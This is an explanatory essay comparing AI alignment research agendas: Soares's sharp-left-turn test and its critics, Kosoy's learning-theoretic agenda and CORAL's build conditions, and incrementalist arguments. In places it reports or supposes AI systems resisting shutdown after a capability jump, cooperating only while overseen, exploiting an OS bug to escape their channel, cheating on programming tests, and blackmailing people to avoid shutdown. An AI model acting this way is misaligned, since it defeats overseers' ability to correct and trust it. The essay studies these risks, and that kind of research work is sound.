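# Judging alignment agendas by whether they lead to a complete solution

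## What the criterion asks, and how Nate Soares applied it

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. The alignment problem is how to do this for systems far more capable than any person, whose work people could not easily check and whose actions they might not be able to undo. Researchers organize their efforts into agendas, each a planned line of work with stated goals and some reason to think that reaching them would help. One agenda might aim to build tools for reading what goes on inside a neural network, and another might aim to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

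The field doesn't have enough people or money to pursue every alignment agenda, so it needs a way to compare them. One proposed criterion is whether an agenda has a plausible path to a complete solution, meaning a method that would keep AI acting as intended even when it is far more capable than people. Incrementalists reject this criterion, holding that partial, mostly empirical results can add up to adequate safety without anyone planning the whole route in advance. Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that helped found the field, when he applied a version of the criterion in 2022 to most of the agendas he knew of. He concluded that few of them passed.

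### What would count as complete

How demanding the criterion is depends on what "complete" means. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, gives it a fairly modest meaning. He starts from two goals. The first is safety, by which he means avoiding a "loss of control" in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, people fail to correct this, and such systems become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task. People who could use such an AI to cure cancer but chose not to, for example, would still have access.

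On this definition, people have solved the alignment problem once they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to do their best work. Carlsmith has separate names for other acceptable outcomes. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, perhaps getting the benefits from narrower AI or enhanced human minds. They *handle* it if they build such agents but can safely use them only in limited ways, such as for mathematical research.

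This is a much weaker goal than building an AI that people could trust with unlimited power. Some older writing on alignment aimed for roughly that kind of AI, one that fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. The reasoning was that nobody could restrain or correct a superintelligence, so its goals would have to be exactly right from the start. Carlsmith doesn't take those premises for granted. He also doesn't require a method that works for the most powerful AI physically possible, or one that keeps people safe forever. If the first superintelligent systems are safe, they could help with the next ones, and if they couldn't find a safe way to go further, people wouldn't have found one without them either. He admits that one developer could solve the problem in his sense while somebody else's rogue AI is already loose.

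Soares's stated bar for safety is low, despite his reputation for demanding more. In a footnote, he says he is happy to call a system safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he describes the search for provable safety guarantees as "silly". He would give the first very capable AIs simple, limited goals and leave the larger questions for later. But he insists that whatever alignment a system has should survive one particular event.

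### The test and the sharp left turn

Soares went through the field in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), mostly in short dialogues between himself and imagined versions of other researchers. He never writes his test out as a procedure, but he applies much the same one each time:

1. Name the hard part of the problem, the difficulty that any successful approach must overcome.
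2. Suppose that the agenda succeeds by its own lights, so that its researchers reach the goals they set themselves.
3. Ask whether the hard part, or a large piece of it, would then be solved.

The odds of success don't affect the outcome of these steps, so an agenda can pass with almost no chance of working, or fail even if it is certain to reach its goals.

Soares had identified what he considers the hard part in his preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that at some point an AI's capabilities will suddenly generalize far beyond its training, enough for it to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, while its alignment fails to generalize with them. He calls this the sharp left turn. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors only to spread their genes, and it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire. Those drives worked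 well enough in apes that could not reason about genes. When humans became able to reason about genes, they invented condoms rather than adopting the spread of their genes as a goal.

Soares argues that capabilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does because accurate, effective thinking has a simple underlying structure, a little like arithmetic, and very different training tasks all push a system towards it. He pictures this as a well into which a learning system slides. The goals that the system uses its thinking for can vary independently, and no comparable well pulls them towards what its developers want. Sliding into the well also undermines earlier alignment training, since an AI trained to accept being switched off becomes able to notice that being switched off would get in the way of almost anything it is trying to do.

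He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its staff train systems in video games and simulations to pursue goals described in English, to leave a game when certain characters tell them to, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. Everything works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the systems' capabilities jump, and the training against resisting shutdown stops working. Soares is clear that he does not mean a jump through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself; humans became far more capable than other animals without doing that.

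Soares acknowledges that good behaviour before the turn is little evidence against his story, because the story predicts it. He expects people who are sceptical now to remain so until it is too late. He says he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if he saw AI pass certain capability thresholds with no such turn. He does not specify the thresholds and hopes only to recognize them when he sees them, so it is hard for anyone else to check whether AI has already passed them.

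### Four verdicts

As a deliberately simple test, Soares uses an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond and keeps doing so after its capabilities take off. Nobody wants such an AI, but diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Soares thinks the field has basically no idea how to point a very capable system even at that goal.

**Truthful AI** does poorly on this criterion because it assumes a solution to the hard part of the problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt and others had proposed developing AI systems that reliably tell the truth. In the dialogue, the imagined Cotton-Barratt suggests that people could ask such a system whether it is plotting anything. Soares replies that truthfulness would be a fine property to have, but asks how developers would get it into the system and keep it there through the sharp left turn. Truth is also harder to specify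 than diamond, because it depends on what the operators believe and on which ways of explaining something to them count as manipulation.

The real Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that the work had never been aimed at the hard part. He thought it might leave society better placed to deal with problems like alignment, and might draw in talented people who would otherwise work on something else. He said he had not attacked the hard part directly because he could not yet see it clearly and feared that a premature attempt would miss the point. His reply rebuts the charge that he had overlooked the problem, but not Soares's verdict.

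**Eliciting latent knowledge** (ELK), an agenda from the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, aims to train one system to report what another AI knows, including things that human overseers cannot see for themselves. Soares has two objections. The first is that an AI's sudden gains might not come from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train neural networks. Much of what humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and an AI might likewise pick up abilities that its developers cannot reach by further training. The second is that the AI might form new concepts that the reporting system cannot decode. If scientists had scanned mammal brains throughout evolution and learned to decode the visual cortex, their tools would have worked up to the primates and then failed on a human thinking about topology. If the reporting system does keep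 pace with the AI, it becomes a highly capable mind that somebody has to keep honest, which is the same problem that truthful AI faces.

A researcher from the ELK project objected that this misdescribed its aim, which was to get reliable answers to a narrow set of questions, enough to judge whether an action's consequences were good. The project did not rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, since the AI might not know. The answers would be one part of giving an AI the right training objective. Whether the AI then comes to pursue that objective is a separate problem, and the sharp left turn is mostly part of that problem. Both sides therefore agree that ELK leaves Soares's hard part unsolved, but they disagree about whether that is a fair complaint against one component of a solution.

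Soares is more favorable to **interpretability**, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and supports more of it without reservation. But he thinks it could solve the hard part only if three things were true: the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI had a design that people can aim, and the tools gave people a deep enough understanding to aim it. He doubts all three. He complains that researchers have chosen easier goals, which they could reach without getting near the ambitious ones. If some of them did aim at the hard part, he would count it as a real attempt.

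**Natural abstractions**, John Wentworth's agenda, passes the criterion even though Soares expects it to fail. Wentworth's hypothesis is that facts about the world largely determine which concepts are useful, so very different minds will arrive at similar ones. If that is right and researchers work out the format these concepts share, they might be able to find a given concept inside an alien mind and track it as the mind's picture of the world changes. Soares regards this as the first step towards directing an AI at something chosen in advance. But he does not believe the hypothesis in the form the agenda would need, and he considers even wildly successful interpretability slightly more likely than the agenda's success.

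In Soares's view, at least nine of the approaches assumed the hard part away or tried to go around it. He listed about three MIRI-supported approaches that attack some piece of it, including Vanessa Kosoy's work, though he expected such research to take a century at the past decade's pace. He thought one or two others might help if they succeeded beyond his expectations, and that two more offered small safety gains. Soares was the head of MIRI, so his assessment of MIRI-supported work was not independent. He explains the overlap in a footnote, saying that MIRI funds, or offers to fund, most of the researchers who he thinks meet the standard.

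### How strong a rule Soares defends

People who say an agenda should "lead to a solution" may mean any of three rules, and the rules give different results.

- **Full path:** the agenda should have a plausible route to a complete solution. This is the criterion in its strict form.
- **Hard part:** if the agenda succeeds, the hardest difficulty should be solved, even if much else remains to be done.
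- **Clear role:** the researchers should be able to explain how their work fits into some larger effort that could succeed.

Truthful AI, as Cotton-Barratt defends it, has a clear role but fails the hard-part and full-path rules. The same is true of ELK, if one accepts Soares's account of the hard part. Natural abstractions meets the hard-part rule but does not yet meet the full-path rule, because knowing where a concept sits in an AI's mind is not enough to direct the AI at it. Even the imagined Wentworth in the dialogue calls the agenda only a big chunk of the problem.

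Soares's text supports the hard-part rule. Near the start of the post, he says that solutions to his hard part are "necessary but not sufficient", and he endorses work on "a variety of other real problems". In the preceding post, he lists sociopolitical and moral hurdles alongside the technical ones. He is even less strict with the MIRI-supported approaches, crediting them with attacking a piece of the hard part while saying that the pieces are too small and progress too slow to raise the odds much. His complaint is about how the field as a whole divides its effort, so it would be wrong to accuse him of demanding a finished plan from every researcher.

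### The portfolio argument

That also explains how Soares can praise an agenda he expects to fail. He writes that if he could give about a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated" agendas the same verdict he gave natural abstractions, with two hundred people working on them, he would start to think the odds were favourable.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that each of 100 agendas has a 1% chance of solving the hard part, and that their outcomes are independent. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With five agendas, close to the number that Soares thought were really trying, that chance is about 5%. If the 100 agendas are instead fully correlated, so that they succeed or fail together, it is 1%, the same as for a single agenda.

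The argument therefore depends on the variety of agendas at least as much as on their number. If funders choose every agenda by its bearing on the same hard part, all the agendas share a premise, and they could all miss the hard part if it lies elsewhere. Soares does not discuss this difficulty.

Others have since taken up the idea of spreading bets. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, have formed a nonprofit called Sequent because they think alignment "is not on track". Sequent will run a portfolio of under-resourced research bets, looking for techniques that would give more confidence that superintelligent systems are safe.

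### Objections from the researchers he discussed

The most important replies in the comments concerned the first step of the test. Soares had combined two alignment researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, into a single imagined speaker who hopes that careful training will be enough. Ngo answered that he gave Soares's view a credence of perhaps 20% while taking many other possibilities seriously. He said he was worried for the same reasons as Soares but could not see why Soares was so confident. Soares had also argued that the clever ideas he had considered would all fail. Ngo replied that unexpected ideas are, by definition, ones that nobody has considered yet.

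Shah went further and called the sharp left turn unlikely. He took Soares to be claiming, first, that capabilities have roughly one natural structure, which nearly any generally intelligent AI will have unless its builders understand intelligence deeply. The second claim was that an AI's capabilities and alignment will therefore both start out muddled, and at some point the capabilities will become clean while the alignment stays muddled. Shah doubted the first claim and thought that stronger human oversight during training might change what structure the capabilities take. He agreed that his own plans did little to address Soares's scenario. He was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he expected, mainly by making overseers better at spotting problems in an AI's results and reasoning. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, likewise did not yet see the sharp left turn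 as a bottleneck that kept recurring across approaches.

Other commenters criticized the evolution analogy. One argued that evolution shaped people's learning process and reward circuitry rather than acting directly on their goals, which each person acquired over a lifetime. On that view, the better comparison for an AI in training is a human growing up, whose values and abilities develop together. The debate continues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, where Steven Byrnes (2025) lays out the case from evolution and then argues that the analogy is not a great one.

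Suppose the 100 agendas in the portfolio illustration help only if Soares is right about the hard part. If the probability that he is right is 20%, as Ngo estimated, the portfolio's chance of success drops from 63% to about 13%. It is harsh to assume the agendas would otherwise be useless, since a good theory of concepts or of agents would probably help even if Soares is wrong. Still, anyone who applies the hard-part rule has to be right about the hard part first, and informed people disagreed widely about it.

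One commenter also objected to Soares's method, saying he would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases when the researchers' published words were available to quote. Soares had already conceded much of this. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting people, and explained that he had stopped checking the dialogues with them because it delayed the post. Without those checks, he judged two agendas against goals their researchers did not have, as the replies from Cotton-Barratt and the ELK project show.

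### What Soares and MIRI have said since

MIRI has largely turned away from technical research. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The update adds in a footnote that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, both believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should pursue human cognitive enhancement instead.

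That is a change from the 2022 posts, in which Soares called alignment a normal scientific problem, of a kind humanity had solved before, and attributed his pessimism to how few people were working on it. He also dismissed "superbabies", meaning children engineered for higher intelligence, in two sentences, as another way of avoiding the hard part that there was probably no time for anyway.

MIRI (2025) says that its main focus was technical research until about 2022 and that it has since worked on raising the alarm. The institute still does some technical work, but this is a much smaller share of what it does. MIRI (2026) holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In describing its mission, the institute calls for AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. Late in 2026, Soares and two other people endorsed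 a post about the extinction threat on MIRI's behalf.

Work continues on natural abstractions, the agenda that Soares praised but expected to fail. Gretta Duleba (2026) writes in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that she has worked on it full time since January with Wentworth, who explains the theory to her for a few hours at a time. Each session gives her about a week's worth of material to work through.

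## Vanessa Kosoy's agenda as a path to a complete solution

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is one of the few that Soares credited with attacking a piece of the hard part, but its goal is larger. Kosoy, who leads a small group called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that researchers could use to design a superhuman AI and prove, under stated assumptions, that it will act on its user's values. In her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she writes that she is "fairly optimistic" that the agenda leads to a solution to alignment.

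Kosoy is associated with the criterion through her arguments and the way she has built her own programme, though she does not appear to have stated it as a rule for judging other people's agendas. She comes closest in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), where she faults ELK because, as far as she knows, it has produced no "end-to-end solution" even by Christiano's own standards.

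### Why Kosoy thinks a theory is necessary

One of her arguments is that a trend can hold through every measurement of today's systems and then break in the systems researchers worry about, which will be larger, will work in new domains and may run on different algorithms. In an interview with Will Petillo from around the start of 2024, Kosoy describes purely empirical models as always looking one step ahead, when the cliff is three steps ahead. She thinks theory and experiment together extrapolate far better than experiment alone, but she considers theory the neglected half and would put any extra effort there.

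She also argues that a proof makes it clearer what people have to trust. Every proof starts from assumptions, so none can show outright that a real AI is safe. But anyone who accepts the proof only has to worry about those assumptions, instead of a long chain of plausible steps, any of which might be wrong or hide a premise. Cryptographers already work like this. They prove that a protocol is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard, and then try to establish whether the problem is hard. Kosoy admits that a provably secure protocol can't help someone who uses their birthday as a password. Somebody would still have to check that an actual AI satisfies the assumptions, and that might take physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

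Kosoy's broadest argument applies to any aspect of intelligent agency that people don't understand. She argues that an AI without that aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity. If an AI does have it, nobody knows why or how, and the AI is probably misaligned, because few possible goals match human values and a phenomenon the designers can't explain is likely to make them get the goals wrong. Kosoy therefore thinks that every fundamental question about agency is relevant to alignment, even when nobody can point to a particular accident that answering it would prevent.

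The second half of the dilemma is a judgment about probabilities, and engineers have often made things work before they understood them. For example, nobody has a good theory of why deep learning, the method behind current AI, works as well as it does. Kosoy replies that engineers can normally try again after a failure. She expects AI companies to fix current problems, such as users talking chatbots out of their safety rules, by adjusting the systems until the problems mostly go away. That stops working when a failure is a global catastrophe, because "once everyone is dead, the trial is over." Her dilemma is therefore much stronger for systems whose first serious failure would be irreversible than for existing systems.

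*AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023) makes further objections to trial and error, which Kosoy describes as a cycle of finding a new capability, aligning it, testing the result and starting again. The new capability may leak to careless developers before anyone has aligned it. Tests may be misleading, because an AI might cooperate only while people have power over it. If the next advance changes the design substantially, the old alignment techniques may be useless, and careful developers would then have to start over while others continue.

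One commenter on that post replied that the case for mathematics is only an intuition. He doubted that anyone could "math all the way from atoms to human values" in a form that engineers could implement, and thought machine learning and psychology more useful, though neither relies much on rigorous proof. Kosoy had anticipated doubts about whether such a theory is possible, and writes in a footnote that a competent civilization would at least make a serious attempt at one before trying something else. That is a good reason to fund the attempt, but it does not make success more likely.

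### Why a harmless AI is not enough

Safety alone doesn't meet Kosoy's standard for a solution. Her example is an algorithm that does nothing, which is perfectly safe. Somebody could still build a hostile superintelligence, and a harmless AI in another laboratory wouldn't stop them. A solution therefore has to be capable enough to serve as what she calls an AI defense system, which either prevents people from creating unaligned AI or disables it afterwards.

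This standard is stricter than Carlsmith's definition, which a developer can meet without stopping anyone else's rogue AI. It also explains why Kosoy puts little hope in AI that imitates people. Such a system might be safe while it stays close to human behaviour, but defending the world would take superhuman planning, far outside its training data, and nobody knows whether it would still behave well there.

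### From AIXI to regret bounds

The LTA starts from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works. It assigns higher initial probabilities to shorter programs, updates the probabilities as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. This makes it extremely capable in theory, but not at all safe. Nobody can build it, because some of the programs run forever and no general method can tell which. Kosoy plans to fix the model's gaps until it describes agents that could exist, and then to prove properties of those agents.

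Most of the results Kosoy wants to prove are regret bounds. An algorithm's regret after T steps is the expected total reward of the best possible policy in that environment minus the algorithm's own expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, which is a precise sense in which the algorithm has learned. A regret bound guarantees safety only if researchers choose an objective on which no algorithm could score well while doing what they fear.

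The first gap is **computation**. Efficient learning algorithms exist for worlds with a fairly small number of states, but those worlds are far too simple to represent reality. Kosoy hopes to find a "frugal universal prior", a set of starting beliefs that can describe a great variety of phenomena and is structured so that an agent can learn efficiently.

**Irreversible mistakes**, which she calls traps, cause a different problem. Suppose in one world pressing button A gives a reward of 1 at every later step and pressing B gives 0 forever, and in another world the rewards are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in presses A with probability p. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. Whatever p is, one of those is at least T/2, so no algorithm can have a useful regret bound that covers both worlds. Most published bounds avoid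 this by assuming the agent can undo anything.

Even under that assumption, an agent can need far more time to learn a fact than the amount of information in the fact would suggest. Imagine a terminal that gives a reward only when the agent enters the right 20-digit binary password, and that lets the agent try again after each mistake. The password contains only 20 bits, but the agent has to guess among about a million possibilities, and each extra digit doubles that number.

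The third gap is that **the real world is too complex for the agent to model**. Standard results assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. This cannot be true of an agent that is smaller than the world and has to deal with other agents that model it in turn. Kosoy and Alex Appel, her colleague at CORAL, developed infra-Bayesianism to handle this. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, so it can predict some things and leave others open. Kosoy's example is an endless string of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is zero. The hypothesis contains every distribution that fits this pattern, whatever it predicts about the even-numbered bits, and the agent can learn the pattern without a theory of the rest.

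AIXI has other flaws that matter for alignment. Its goals depend only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they may never see, such as how many others have malaria. It also judges hypotheses by how simply they predict its own inputs. Physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields, which would be far more complicated if written as equations for points on somebody's retina. Kosoy's extension of the theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, lets an agent reason about the universe without putting itself at the centre.

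Researchers would wait until this theory is mature before designing an alignment protocol, which specifies what the AI should do and how it learns to do it. They would then test the theory with experiments chosen to do little harm if it is wrong, return to the mathematics whenever a test failed, and move to more ambitious tests until they were ready to deploy a defense system. Kosoy also wants work on AI capabilities outside this process to stop as far as possible. The theory could help people build more powerful AI, so she would put off the problems whose solutions are most directly useful for that.

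### A worked example

Kosoy makes as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them after she has a solution. Her early protocol assumed that the action a user is most likely to take is always the best one. Its successor, delegative reinforcement learning, assumed only that the user sometimes takes the best action and never falls into a trap. An AI that can hand control back to such a user has a regret bound even in a world with traps, because it only takes actions it is fairly confident the user might take.

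In 2021 she proposed a protocol with weaker assumptions still, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. It takes its name from the principle that an AI should not make things worse, by the user's own lights, than leaving the user to handle them alone. Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher who later wrote about the sharp left turn, explained it roughly as follows:

1. The user works on a hard task at a computer. She regularly reports how likely she thinks she is to succeed or fail within the next hour, the next day and so on, if she carries on without help.
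2. The AI watches. It learns what she tends to do, and which actions tend to make her more optimistic later.
3. For the next hour, the AI draws several samples from its model of what she might do, and picks the one that it predicts will leave her most optimistic.
4. It takes over for that hour only if it can show that this beats leaving her in charge. Then it repeats the process.

In Byrnes's numerical example, the user is rightly 99% confident of avoiding disaster in the next hour, so a plan drawn from her own behaviour has at most a 1% chance of disaster. The AI draws five such plans and, in the worst case, mistakes any disastrous one for an excellent one and picks it. The risk is then the chance that at least one of the five is disastrous, which is at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. An AI that searched every possible plan for the one with the best predicted result would have no such limit,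 and could choose something disastrous that the user would almost never do.

A 5% risk every hour would still be terrible, because over ten hours it could add up to about 40%, compared with about 10% for the user alone. So the fourth step is essential, because the AI has to show that the better plans it finds the rest of the time outweigh the added risk. The guarantee is also only relative to the user's own chances. If she is likely to fail at her task, a guarantee that the AI won't lower her chances may not be enough to save anyone.

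### Whether the assumptions hide the hard part

The proof assumes that the user judges her short-term risks accurately and that the AI's predictions stay within a known margin of error. It also covers only what the AI does through its intended output, so it would not apply to an AI that exploited a bug in the operating system to send messages over the internet. Kosoy has suggested running the AI on encrypted data to prevent this, but the known methods are extremely slow.

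Byrnes admires the work and wants it to continue, but he finds this style of argument suspiciously easy. For example, to show that an AI won't stop people from switching it off, researchers following Kosoy's approach define an objective on which such behaviour would score badly, then prove that the algorithm scores close to the best possible. Byrnes has found this problem very hard for every kind of advanced AI he has thought about, so he suspects that the hard part is whether a sufficiently capable algorithm with such a bound exists, which the argument assumes.

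Byrnes also has a specific reason to doubt that assumption. To predict better than a researcher how her new idea will turn out, the AI must be able to invent the idea itself and work through its consequences. He thinks this requires a system that actively pursues understanding, choosing what to think about based on which thoughts have been rewarding. Such a system could work out that staying switched on would help it understand more. If he is right, nobody can prove the regret bound without first solving the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

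Kosoy answered with the cryptography analogy. A proof that a protocol is secure covers every attack the model allows without listing the ways an attacker might try to break it, and producing such a proof takes a great deal of work. She added that her mathematics does include hidden goals, as hypotheses in the AI's starting beliefs that behave like hostile agents, and that she was already trying to formalize agents that choose what to think about. She also uses the failures that worry Byrnes to check whether she has accidentally assumed a problem away.

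That is a fair defence of the method, since a short argument from a strong theorem is legitimate if somebody has proved the theorem. But it doesn't settle whether the theorem can be proved. Cryptographers trust their main assumptions because capable people have spent decades trying to break them. Nobody has yet produced a practical superhuman learner that satisfies the bound Kosoy needs, so researchers have nothing comparable to try to break.

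### The protocol at the end of the path

Kosoy's main candidate for a full solution is more ambitious than Hippocratic learning, which keeps the AI close to what its user might do. In 2023 she called this candidate Physicalist Superimitation, and computational superimitation (COSI) appears to be its current form. It is a kind of value learning, in which an AI works out what people want and then pursues it. Simple versions of value learning infer a person's goals from behaviour and assume the person is perfectly rational. They also lack a reliable way to separate the person from the rest of the world, so an AI might take over the keyboard and treat its own typing as evidence of what the user wants.

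Kosoy's protocol defines the user as a computation that the universe is running. The AI works out which computations are running, identifies the ones that are agents, and uses causal relationships to pick out its user. It then infers the user's values from that computation, which includes thoughts that never show up in behaviour, and it allows for a user who is still learning and makes mistakes. Kosoy says the proposal is not detailed enough to implement. Her agenda therefore outlines a path to a complete solution, but large parts of it still have to be worked out.

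*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a post from May 2026, doubts that anyone could tell when such a definition is right. It argues that every precise statement so far of how an AI should relate to its user has been wrong somewhere, and that unnoticed philosophical confusions could invalidate the next one too. According to the post, very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. This is a difficulty for an agenda that mainly promises to reduce safety to confidence in its assumptions, because two or three specialists can easily share a blind spot.

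### Whether the theory can arrive in time

The agenda's main weakness is that it may take too long. Soares expected work like Kosoy's to take about a century. In 2023, Kosoy was more hopeful that the agenda would eventually lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether one would arrive in time. She thought progress had been good for the hours people had put in, but said that most of the work was still ahead.

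Kosoy disputed Soares's view that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme barely speeds it up. She says the LTA has many problems that people could already work on in parallel, but she has had little chance to show this because her team is so small. Her undated funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists two members, herself and Appel, and spending of about $400,000 over the previous year. She sought money for a third researcher and raised none. The group still produces results. Kosoy's profile on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, lists a 2024 paper on infra-Bayesian learning in a simple setting and a more general one from 2025.

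Her hopes also depended on having a long time. In the interview with Petillo, she expected "multiple decades" before AI posed an existential risk, and thought ten years or less "a little extreme". She does not seem to have published a revised estimate. She reasoned partly that people have several key algorithmic properties that AI then lacked, and that AI would need real breakthroughs to gain them. Outsiders can't easily check how many are still missing, because she avoids saying publicly what more powerful AI would need, since the information could be dangerous. But she also said that language models were not strongly superhuman except in the breadth of their knowledge, and her estimate now looks much too long because AI systems have since proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

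Those same systems could speed up the LTA, which produces an unusual number of precise mathematical questions. If its problems really can be tackled in parallel, thousands of AI systems could work on them without the agenda adding to its staff of two. AI is already helping with related theory. An October 2026 post on how an agent can work against its own future selves, carried by the aggregator LessWrong.ru, contains mathematics that was, according to the post, developed "with substantial AI assistance".

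How much AI provers help depends on how much of the work is proving theorems. If Soares's figure of a century is right and AI cuts the time spent on proofs to zero, the rest still takes 50 years if proofs are half of the labour, or ten if they are 90%. The remaining work includes deciding what "agent" and "user" should mean and whether the assumptions hold for real people and real machines. A proof checker can't certify that a definition captures what somebody cares about. Kosoy raised a related worry in 2023, that goals in AI research may be much easier to specify formally than goals in alignment research. In that case, AI systems that do research would speed up the development of dangerous AI more than the development of her theory.

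### CORAL's conditions for building a superintelligence

The May 2026 post also expressed the hope that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence based on COSI. In June 2026 a comment replied on behalf of its writer and CORAL, noting that Appel might have his own take, so the writer is almost certainly Kosoy. She hopes that CORAL, or whoever uses its work, will build superintelligence on COSI or some later version of it, but only when four things are true:

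- The theory is far more developed than it is now.
- Researchers have validated the assumptions in theory. They have reduced them to a simple core, worked out their implications in detail, and tied them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
- Researchers have validated the assumptions in practice, by building scaled-down models and studying them with interpretability tools derived from the theory.
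- Waiting for stronger validation is not feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

The comment welcomes criticism from other researchers and supports a global moratorium that would also bind CORAL. Without a moratorium, the group does not commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which it expects will never come. The comment gives no measurable threshold for any of the conditions, and CORAL would presumably decide for itself whether it had met them.

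The conditions must all hold, so a race with other developers does not by itself justify building. If another project is about to succeed while the theory is still immature, the fourth condition holds but the first three do not, and CORAL has no design it would be willing to run.

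## How partial empirical results are supposed to add up

CORAL's conditions put theory first and leave building until the theory is mature. Much alignment research instead consists of running experiments on existing models and fixing the problems found. None of these fixes is a complete solution, but incrementalists expect them to add up for three reasons: many different strategies need the same tools, developers can correct each generation of models before they build the next, and sufficiently aligned AI can do much of the remaining research.

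### Tools that many strategies need

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defends work on techniques he considers insufficient. He thinks even if researchers perfected all the current proposals and combined them, they would still need luck to align a superintelligence, and could only find out whether they had been lucky by training one. Interpretability tools, for example, can at best give the clearest explanation of a network that a person could follow. That doesn't help if the network relies on concepts that no person can understand.

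He still sees good reasons to do the work. Many alignment strategies require a way to see inside a model, so a better strategy invented later would probably need one too. Practice with one technique also prepares researchers for the next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. The technique is a step towards methods in which an AI helps the raters, though it doesn't solve alignment.

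Shlegeris also says this reasoning could fail if somebody invents an elegant scheme that solves all the smaller problems as special cases of the whole one, because the earlier work on them would then have been wasted. He thinks something similar happened in computer vision and language processing, where modern deep learning made a lot of older research look pointless.

John Wentworth agrees that the best targets are problems that block many approaches at once. His work on abstraction grew out of the theory of agents, but it may also help people build interpretability tools. He rejects the idea that foundational research is useful only at the end, because solving each shared problem opens up new strategies along the way. But he also criticizes most empirical work by this standard, asking whether a result is general enough to stay relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem, when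 several other things will have changed unpredictably. For example, a trick that stops today's chatbots from flattering their users might depend on details of present training methods.

Wentworth thinks most research on current kinds of model fails this test. When another researcher suggested four lines of work as possible exceptions, Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. One was the study of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. He thought much better of interpretability, which he said might plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. So he and Shlegeris agree about interpretability but disagree about most of the other main shared tools.

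The other researcher replied that people are bad at telling in advance which partial results will generalize, and cited the history of AI capabilities. For years, critics held that neural networks only matched surface patterns, and that making them bigger was no progress towards real understanding. The criticism was reasonable and partly correct, but the networks turned out to be a large step forward. When the early language model GPT-2 appeared, nobody could be sure whether it was the start of something general or a passing amusement.

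Capabilities researchers, though, could see their approach working, because larger networks kept getting better at tasks close to the ones the researchers ultimately cared about. Alignment researchers can't yet observe systems far more capable than people, and a line of work that won't contribute to a solution may look just as successful as one that will. The history gives a reason to doubt Wentworth's confidence, but it doesn't show that the work he dismisses will generalize.

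### Correcting one generation before the next

Jan Leike leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that the path from current models to automated alignment researchers looks continuous, so "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." His evidence comes from 2025. Early that year, models from several companies were lying or cheating on programming tests after heavy reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo.

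By November, successive Claude models were doing much better under automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Some fixes were simple. Anthropic added some training data to stop behaviour like blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero and had stayed there when Leike wrote.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no new model will suddenly become powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. New models need a lot of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has so far been smooth.

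Kosoy and Soares reply that this method fails if behaviour changes abruptly, or if developers can learn little about later systems from early evidence. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares compares the method to testing a future dictator by putting him in charge of a town. His neighbours can still beat him up or deny him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

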